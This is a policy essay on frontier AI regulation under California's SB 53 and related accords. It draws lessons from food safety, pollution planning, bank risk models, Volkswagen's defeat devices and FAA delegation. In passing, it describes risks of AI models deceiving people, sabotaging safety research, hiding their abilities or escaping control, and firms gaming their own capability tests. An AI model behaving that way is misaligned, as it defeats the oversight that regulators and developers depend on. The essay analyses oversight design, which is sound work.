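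The moat argument is weaker for start-ups than it first seems, because a stricter SB 53 with the same revenue threshold would still spare most small companies. It would mainly burden OpenAI's large competitors, some of which may already have similar safeguards. It would burden start-ups only if California lowered its thresholds or they grew large enough to cross them.

A wish for uniform rules can explain the request for national regulation, but it does not explain the request to California well, because a stricter law in one state makes the rules less uniform, at least until other states copy it. OpenAI may have expected this, given how closely New York and Illinois had followed SB 53.

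OpenAI may also have been frightened by what its models had done. It had paused some internal work on Astra, a new model it thought might be capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, until it could improve its security. Delaying research was expensive, so the pause is better evidence of concern than a post asking for regulation. But the pause came after the incident, when OpenAI also had investors and regulators to reassure.

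I think pressure from the incident best explains the timing, because OpenAI had much the same technical capacity and rivals in June as in August. The other motives could still have influenced what it asked for. Its motives will be easier to judge when legislators write the text. If OpenAI's concern is sincere, it should support provisions that bind it more tightly than its competitors, such as penalties that rise with revenue, and continue to do so after the incident fades from the news.

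### The White House accord

Two voluntary arrangements in 2026 show how the source of a threat affects what developers agree to. The first followed Anthropic's restricted release in April of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The June order merely invited companies to give the government early access to their models. Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did.

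This seems to fit the model, with a mandatory review as the threat and voluntary testing as the result. But the threat may have been weak from the start, since the administration had opposed AI regulation for more than a year. The companies may also have wanted the government's help with testing for dangerous abilities.

The second arrangement was the accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The companies promised to hire outside auditors, which brought back a form of the audits that California and New York had dropped in 2025, but they face no fine for breaking that promise.

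By then the pressure for binding rules had grown. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general had urged Congress to act, Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills, and some in the industry were calling for a slowdown. But Trump opposed a slowdown. In the model, a regulator who sees little benefit in a law will accept very little in its place, so an accord with Trump was likely to require less of the companies than one with a government ready to legislate.

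The accord may also have helped the companies by weakening the threat of legislation. A member of Congress who thinks outside auditors are already checking the largest developers has less reason to spend time on a bill. Fleckinger and Glachant model this effect, but it seems to have been small so far, since Trahan added audit requirements to her bill after the companies had signed.

The change of majorities in Congress provides a natural test of whether bargaining depends on the threat of a law. The signatories' technical capacity has hardly changed since September, but a federal law has probably become more likely. If the threat matters, they should now be willing to accept more than they did in the accord, such as audits with published results. If they offer no more than before, either they doubt that Trump would sign such a law or the model is incomplete.

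### Whether negotiated rules work better

Bargaining over a rule could improve safety even if companies take part out of self-interest. They know things that officials don't, and people may be more willing to follow a rule they helped to write. American agencies have tested this idea through negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency brings together companies, campaign groups and others the rule will affect to try to agree on a draft before the agency proposes it.

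Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected it to produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Cary Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), mainly by comparing the Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules with those it wrote in the usual way. He found that negotiation saved no appreciable time and did not reduce lawsuits.

For *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had taken part in negotiated and conventional rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with both the process and the resulting rule.

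The two findings are compatible, because people can be pleased with a negotiation that took just as long and still ended in court. We should also expect satisfaction under the threat model, because each side agrees only to terms it prefers to the alternative. In the earlier example, a developer would be satisfied with an agreement at a = 1.3, far below the level that would be best for society. The people who bear the risk are often absent from the negotiation, and interviews with participants cannot show what those absent would think of the result.

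Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, so the negotiated rules may have been easier or more contentious to begin with. And speed, lawsuits and satisfaction don't show whether companies obeyed the negotiated rules more faithfully or cut pollution further.

The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing frontier AI has to a negotiated rule. Companies, academics and campaign groups commented on the drafts. Meta was one of those companies, but it declined to sign the final code.

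## Rules that let a firm write its own safety plan

The state laws that came out of this bargaining require each large developer to write and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and leave most of the detail to the developer. American states have used similar rules to reduce toxic pollution, with modest success. But such rules work badly when a plan is expensive to follow and officials can't tell a strong plan from a weak one, and frontier AI probably has both problems. The rules also give developers a reason to make vague promises, because it is hard to prove that a vague promise has been broken.

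### How a management-based rule works

Food safety offers a concrete example, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe in detail. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry plant must:

1. list what could contaminate the food at each stage of processing
2. choose the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard, such as a cooking step
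3. set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature
4. decide how often to check the limit and what to do when a check fails
5. keep records of what it did.

The plant doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts. Inspectors can read the plan and the records later. The plant breaks the rules if it leaves a required element out of the plan or ships contaminated food.

SB 53 requires much the same of a large AI developer, whose frontier framework sets capability thresholds instead of temperature limits. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its published framework.

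Federal meat inspection and SB 53 differ in what happens when a firm faithfully follows a bad plan. The Department of Agriculture can still act against a plant that ships contaminated meat, and it tests samples for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, although in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that its *Salmonella* standard exceeded its powers, partly because the standard counted bacteria already on the meat when it arrived at the plant. SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of an unreasonably risky model, so a developer that sets its thresholds too high and then respects them has complied.

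### When such rules should work

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a prescriptive rule works well if firms are similar and their technology is stable, and a performance-based rule works well if officials can cheaply measure the harm. When firms vary and the harm is hard to measure, neither is much use, and it makes sense to have the firms do the planning, since they know their operations best. Managers may also think their own rules more reasonable than the government's and follow them more willingly.

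Frontier AI seems to meet these conditions. Models and safeguards change within months, so a required measure could soon be out of date. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will help cause a disaster that has never happened. But Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits as only potential. The firm that knows the most about its risks may not want to spend money on reducing them.

One model divides the firm's choice into two stages. The firm first decides whether to pay for a proper study of its risks, and then whether to carry out the measures it has found, which may save or lose it money. A regulator can penalise the firm for failing to plan, for failing to carry out the plan, or for both.

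| Does the firm expect planning to pay for itself? | Does carrying out the plan turn out to pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary schemes to cut industrial waste |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | Waste-cutting schemes that prove expensive |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

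Coglianese and Lazer think the last situation is probably the most common. Food companies have some reason to avoid poisoning their customers, for example, but investigators often can't trace contamination to a particular plant, so each plant would do too little if left alone.

Forcing a firm to carry out its plan can discourage it from looking for measures that would help the public. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10% chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that helps the public and costs the firm $2 million, and that the regulator will insist on it. The average result is now a loss of $100,000, before counting the cost of the study, and the firm would rather not do the study.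 A firm that did it and found the expensive measure would have a reason to hide what it found.

For an AI developer, the study would include testing a model for dangerous abilities. If a bad result obliges the developer to delay a release, it has a reason to choose an easier test or skip testing that the law doesn't require. Expertise makes this problem worse in one respect. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm runs the least risk of being caught when it leaves out of its plan the hazards that only a specialist would notice, because inspectors are unlikely to find them.

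Requiring a firm to write a safety plan and follow it only works if officials can judge the plan itself as well as the firm's compliance. Otherwise, the firm can write a plan that minimises its own costs and then follow it perfectly. Officials could review plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't, apparently because it has too few staff for the number of plants. Staff numbers should be less of an obstacle in AI, which has a handful of large frontier developers, compared with more than 15,000 sites under the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents. It would be harder to hire people who can tell whether a plan's threshold for hacking ability is too high.

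Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* points out that SB 53 creates no dedicated regulator and does not require developers to test their models with red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave. A developer that breaks its published safety framework also breaks the law, so the analysis understates SB 53 when it describes the law as merely making developers disclose their intentions. But it is right about the content of the framework, which nobody has to approve.

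The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less freedom and doesn't let them simply promise to act responsibly. Signatories still choose their own risk tiers, but according to Zhang and colleagues, they must define the tiers in terms of measurable abilities, include at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier.

### The record in food plants and factories

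The early years of the food rules show how hard it is for officials to judge plans. Coglianese and Lazer report that the FDA could inspect fish processors only once a year and usually looked at a single product line. In about half of these visits the line wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. Fish processors are much smaller than meat plants, so a lack of expertise may explain many of these failures.

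Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously. The inspectors could see whether a plant followed its safety plan, but they lacked the training in microbiology to judge whether the plan was good. Officials at the two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review every plan. This evidence doesn't show whether the food became safer.

Laws to reduce toxic pollution provide better evidence on outcomes. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify the resulting plan. Firms don't have to publish the plan or carry it out. Even so, in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging, although the figure is self-reported and may include facilities that carried out only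 a few projects.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested planning laws in 14 states, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared changes at plants under the laws with changes at other plants. She found that plants under the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source instead of treating it afterwards. Another study of state planning laws, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, puts the reduction in releases at about 12%. The reduction was 24% in states that adopted their laws early and 5% in those that adopted them late.

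Part of the apparent effect may not be real. States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, and the gap between early and late adopters suggests that another state passing a planning law could not expect the same effect. Plants also report their own releases. A law that makes managers study their chemicals could lead them to report more pollution because they find more, or to report less if they want to look good and nobody checks.

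Even if we accept the results, they are only weak evidence that SB 53 will work. A factory that uses less of a toxic chemical also buys less of it, so many plants probably found measures that saved money. In the model above, officials then only need to make firms plan. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability usually loses money by delaying the model, at least in the short run, so it needs a stronger reason to follow its plan. Even for pollution, Coglianese and Nash (2005) conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make such strategies the main way of protecting the environment.

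The chemical industry's American trade association started Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged public trust in chemical companies. Members had to adopt a set of management practices for safety and the environment, but in the programme's first decade they faced no explicit penalty for ignoring them. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) treats the programme as a voluntary version of rules that let a firm write its own safety plan.

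King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic releases of the programme's members with those of chemical firms that had not joined. Members improved more slowly. Joining was voluntary, and firms with serious pollution problems may have signed up to protect their reputations, so the comparison doesn't prove that membership slowed anyone down. But it is evidence against the claim that the programme made its members much cleaner. King and Lenox conclude that an industry will struggle to regulate itself without explicit sanctions.

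*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three reasons for this. The worst firms have the most to gain from membership as a sign of good conduct, members can make less effort once they have joined, and firms outside the programme benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. The trade association later tightened the programme, and by 2002 it had replaced the old practices with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes usually face an outside threat, such as regulation or pressure from campaigners, and have a clear and impartial way to check compliance.

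Close official attention also seems to help firms keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were less likely to follow through. Self-policing therefore did not replace inspection.

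### Why vague promises are safer

A legal duty to follow a safety plan changes what a firm wants to put in it. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to delay any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model will pass, and a delay would cost $50 million. If it breaks the promise, it expects to pay a penalty, adjusted for the chance that it escapes punishment.

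| Expected penalty for breaking the promise | What the developer would do if the model passed | Average cost of making the promise |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Break the promise | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | Keep the promise | $10 million |

If the developer instead promises to take "appropriate measures", it loses close to nothing in either row, because almost anything it does will count as keeping the promise.

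A developer risks little by making a precise promise if the penalty for breaking it is small, but it won't keep the promise. A large penalty will make the developer keep a precise promise, but also gives it a strong reason not to make one. Raising fines alone therefore might not make a law like SB 53 work better. Legislators would also need to require a certain level of precision in safety plans.

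Regulators can require a safety plan to be specific enough to check without choosing the safety measures themselves. Massachusetts only asks firms for a reasonable, good-faith effort to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules on chemical accidents are more exact. A plant must write clear operating instructions for eight situations and tasks, including start-up and emergency shutdown, and retrain its staff at least every three years. The plant still decides what the instructions are, but an inspector can easily see if they are missing. A version for AI might require the developer to specify, for each threshold, a test, a score and what it will do when a model reaches that threshold.

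The numbers in the example are invented, and fines are only one consequence of breaking a promise. Given California's current penalties, a large developer may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity. Developers also have good reasons to be vague, because tests of dangerous abilities are still improving. A developer that commits to a poor test could delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one. A vague framework is therefore only weak evidence that the developer wants to avoid being held to it.

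### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed how much 12 companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. These four areas have equal weight. A criterion scores 0% if the framework doesn't mention it and 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

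| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
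| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The last row combines the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied the best parts of every framework would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow from older industries. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%.

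Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used discretionary language about significant steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Almost none described a process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed.

The two top-scoring companies are leading developers with strong technical teams, so expertise may help a company write a fuller plan. But expertise isn't enough, since Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon scored below G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", though it presumably had the expertise to write something firmer. Cohere came last, but it did explain that it left out some risks because it considered the research on dangerously autonomous AI too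 immature. A short plan may also be reasonable for a company whose models are less powerful.

xAI shows why a company might prefer not to be exact. A draft of its framework set specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version of August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Keeping them would have meant that a model already on the market was over the line. That could have been why xAI dropped them, or it could have decided that they were in the wrong place. The final text doesn't tell us which.

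The scores can't show whether legal liability made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic's version dated from May 2025 and xAI's from August 2025, before California passed SB 53, so their vague wording needs another explanation. Scoring versions written after January 2026 on the same criteria would be a useful test, especially if the researchers scored discretionary language separately.

The scores have other limits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a framework can score well with thresholds that are far too high. They did not examine what companies do in practice, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. The criteria come from a risk management scheme adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third.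 No company has shown that it could carry out all the practices behind the 54% figure at once.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has had a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing severe risks, since 2023. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, and the risk of models sabotaging work or escaping control. It also describes how Anthropic tests its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

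Anthropic said it would use the compliance framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. The older policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. Stelling and colleagues considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive, so they scored it instead of the compliance framework.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy, adding safety roadmaps and risk reports but weakening a central promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Writing about several other frameworks, Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies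 which measure their own risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards together.

Having two documents could reduce Anthropic's legal risk. If only the compliance framework counts as its frontier framework under SB 53, breaking the voluntary policy isn't a violation, and Anthropic can change that policy without the public justification that the law requires. The company could then make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and enforceable ones in the compliance framework. But a court might not agree, since the law applies to how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whatever it calls its documents.

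The order of events doesn't show why Anthropic did this. It had supported SB 53, and it may simply have wanted a document organised around the topics the law lists. Keeping ambitious promises where the attorney general can't enforce them could even be good for safety, if the alternative is not making them. The rewrite may have been more a response to competition than to California's law, because Anthropic could have weakened a voluntary pledge at any time.

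Comparing the texts would be more informative than comparing the dates. Liability would be a poor explanation for the split if the compliance framework contained all the precise commitments in the May 2025 policy, and a better explanation if it kept only the vague ones, although Anthropic might also have left out promises that the law didn't require. The same comparison would be worth making for OpenAI, which had already made safety commitments in its Preparedness Framework when it published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

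### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

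OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that a high rating alone triggered these safeguards. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. On this reading, it had broken its own framework and therefore the law.

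OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't need the safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, disagreed, writing that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

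Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, someone still had to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test for this and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. To prove a violation, an outsider would have to win the argument about the wording and then another about how to measure the model's independence, and OpenAI held most of the evidence on the second.

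The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so OpenAI and its critics had no official ruling. The office later subpoenaed OpenAI over other incidents involving its models. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what counts as breaking a framework.

OpenAI benefited from the ambiguity, but that doesn't mean it planned to. It wrote the framework before SB 53 existed, when a badly drafted sentence carried no legal risk. A requirement meant only for highly autonomous models would also make some sense. OpenAI's choice to clarify the sentence in the safety report for the model in question is harder to defend. If it had first revised the framework and published a justification, outsiders could have judged the new rule before OpenAI applied it to a model.

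A court or the attorney general could discourage such disputes by interpreting ambiguous promises against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with insurance contracts. Developers would then have a reason to write clearly, though they might also promise less.

### When firms decide whether a rule applies to them

New York City's law on hiring software shows how much can depend on a key decision left to the firms being regulated. Unlike a management-based rule, it requires an audit rather than a plan. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools to choose between candidates have had to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

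The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as cases where the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or is used to overrule a human conclusion. An employer usually decides for itself whether its hiring process fits this definition, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

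For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them because their recruiters had enough say in hiring decisions. An employer with an unfavourable audit had a reason to decide this, because publishing the results could help a rejected candidate sue. The investigators could not tell these cases apart, and neither could an official without access to the employers' records.

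Frontier developers have less room to decide that SB 53 doesn't cover them, because coverage depends on two numbers, revenue and training compute, although developers count the compute themselves. They have far more room inside their own safety frameworks, where they decide whether a model has reached a threshold and which safeguards follow. OpenAI claimed that its model fell outside one of the company's own rules, not that SB 53 didn't apply to the company. An employer might similarly say that a recruiter, not the software, had made the decision.

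## When the regulated firm measures its own risk

A capability threshold in a frontier framework constrains a developer only if someone measures the model's abilities correctly, and that someone is usually the developer. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's own staff judged whether the model could work independently for long periods. Regulators of banks, cars and aircraft also depend on figures from the firms they regulate. Evidence from these industries suggests that skilled firms often use their control over the measurements to look safer than they are, and that outside checks help most when the firm neither chooses nor pays the checker.

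The problem arises because a firm knows more than its regulator about how it produced the figures it reports. The regulator sees a reported figure, such as a laboratory emissions reading or a model's score on a hacking test. The firm can improve that figure by becoming safer or by measuring in a more flattering way, and technical expertise helps with both.

Suppose a rule requires a firm's reported risk to fall by 10 points. The firm achieves x points through real safety work, which costs kx²/2, and the rest through flattering measurement, which costs g(10 − x)²/2. The cost g includes the chance of getting caught. The total is lowest when kx = g(10 − x), so

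x = 10g/(k + g)

| Firm | k | g | Real reduction | Reduction on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Skilled at safety work | 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Skilled at flattering measurement | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Skilled at both | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Skilled at both, with outside checks | 5 | 20 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

All five firms report the same improvement. Expertise makes a firm safer only if it lowers the cost of safety work by a larger proportion than the cost of flattering measurement. Outside checks raise g, which pushes the firm towards real work. (The numbers are invented, and some firms would report honestly even if nobody checked.)

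### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders bear the first losses. Under the international Basel I rules of 1988, a bank generally needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own risk models instead. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns this estimate into a capital requirement. The table shows the formula's results for an unsecured loan to a large company, with standard assumptions about the loan's length and the loss if the borrower defaults.

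| Estimated chance of default | Capital needed per €100 lent |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | €2.5 |
| 0.5% | €5.9 |
| 2.1% | €9.9 |
| 2.5% | €10.4 |

Cutting the estimate of a borrower's yearly chance of default from 0.5% to 0.1% saves a bank €3.4 of capital, while cutting it from 2.5% to 2.1% saves only about €0.5. Banks therefore gain most from being optimistic about borrowers that already look safe. Errors in these estimates are also hard to spot, because such companies rarely default. Among 200 borrowers, the difference between 0.1% and 0.5% is less than one default a year.

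*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies what German banks did with this freedom. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 applied to use their own models, and those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over several years. During the transition, two banks could therefore lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of default, while only one bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

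Risk estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than estimates for the same company in the same year that were not used this way. The averages for 2008 to 2012 show which estimates were wrong.

| Loans by the 45 banks | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not yet determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

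The banks underestimated default rates on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, and slightly overestimated them on other loans. The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest for the quarter of loans that looked safest, where the banks predicted that 0.06% of borrowers would default and 0.53% did. The banks had to hold €1.9 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending on these loans, but would have had to hold €6.1 if they had used the actual default rate. Across all the loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates, Behn and colleagues put the capital shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76% of what the banks were required to hold against the unsecured part of those loans.

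A lack of expertise is a poor explanation for why the approved models understated how many borrowers would default. These models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at identifying which borrowers would default, and supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years.

Most of the underestimation came from new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before. The banks do not seem to have simply lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform gave banks less reason to record unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers.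 A model that was accurate when supervisors approved it can become inaccurate if staff change what they put into it.

Some of this may have been unintentional. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one with the most optimistic model may offer the best terms and win the loan. Its new loans will then include too many whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risk. (The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.) Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower risk estimates for the same borrower, as we would expect if they were trying to save capital.

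The reform favoured large banks, because only they could afford the modelling and supervision it required. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. Technical capacity therefore gave them both access to a more lenient rule and the means to exploit it. But among the 45, the larger banks understated default rates less, so the most capable banks were not the worst offenders on this measure.

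In the United States, regulators collect several banks' estimates for the same shared loan, which allows a more direct comparison. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the estimates that 15 very large banks made for almost 15,000 such loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default. The average difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The pattern also held within each bank over time, so it does not just reflect some banks always being more relaxed about risk.

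The two studies disagree about which loans have the largest bias. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers, where they argued that a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found it among riskier borrowers, where they argued that a bank needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Since the same formula can explain opposite results, the link with low capital is better evidence of the banks' motives. Banks' estimates can also differ for honest reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the differences to lenders' credit models and private information as well as to their incentives.

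German supervisors could reject a bad model, but they had to examine hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. Later international reforms set minimum values for banks' estimates and limited how far a bank's own models can reduce its total capital. The European Central Bank also began a review in 2017 that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. Limiting the benefit of a low estimate works even when officials cannot prove that the estimate is wrong. An AI law could similarly require certain safeguards for every model above a given size, regardless of the developer's own test results.

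### Cars that did better in the laboratory

Emission limits for cars are performance-based rules, and unlike the risk of an AI catastrophe, exhaust gases are easy to measure. But engineers know the conditions of the laboratory test and can design the car to meet the limits under those conditions.

Volkswagen illegally installed software in certain diesel cars that detected an official emissions test and turned the emission controls on fully only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The rules initially relied on Volkswagen's word, since manufacturers must certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet the standards, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. The software affected about 482,000 cars in the United States and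 was discovered after an independent analysis, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*. In September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks to find such software (EPA, 2015).

Volkswagen had the technology to control emissions in the laboratory, since its cars could meet the limit there. Keeping the controls fully on in everyday driving would presumably have reduced performance or required more maintenance. Volkswagen needed good engineers to write software that recognised a test, and a less capable company might have had to choose between making cleaner cars and failing the test.

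European fuel tests suggest that measurements that favoured the carmaker were widespread. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' official fuel consumption with the fuel they used on the road. Reynaert told the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases that the gap was about 10% in 2004, which he considered normal. From 2007, European emission standards and national taxes began to reward low official fuel consumption. By the 2014 model year the average gap was more than 50%, according to a research brief on the study, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*. The brief estimates that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policies began was false.

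Suppose a car's official fuel use falls from 7 to 5 litres per 100 km, while the gap between laboratory and road use grows from 10% to 40%. Fuel use on the road then falls by only 0.7 litres, from 7.7 to 7.0, so about two-thirds of the official 2-litre improvement does not occur on the road.

The gap grew by similar amounts at all the carmakers, which suggests that it came more from the test and the rewards attached to it than from a few dishonest companies. Carmakers could get a lower rating without illegal software by preparing a test car in ways that no ordinary owner would.

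Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers probably gained overall. Gaming a test costs less than improving an engine, and in their simulations carmakers passed on enough of the saving in lower prices to outweigh the harm to buyers from misleading ratings. The extra carbon emissions harmed the public. Chemical company managers who feared upsetting their customers had a reason to do more than the law required, but customers who gain from gamed tests don't give a firm that reason. Businesses that buy access to an AI model might likewise prefer an earlier, cheaper release to a more demanding test for risks that would fall mainly on other people.

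### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. They check designs and tests as the FAA's representatives while the manufacturer pays them. In the late 2010s, around 1,500 people selected by Boeing had this role at the company, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

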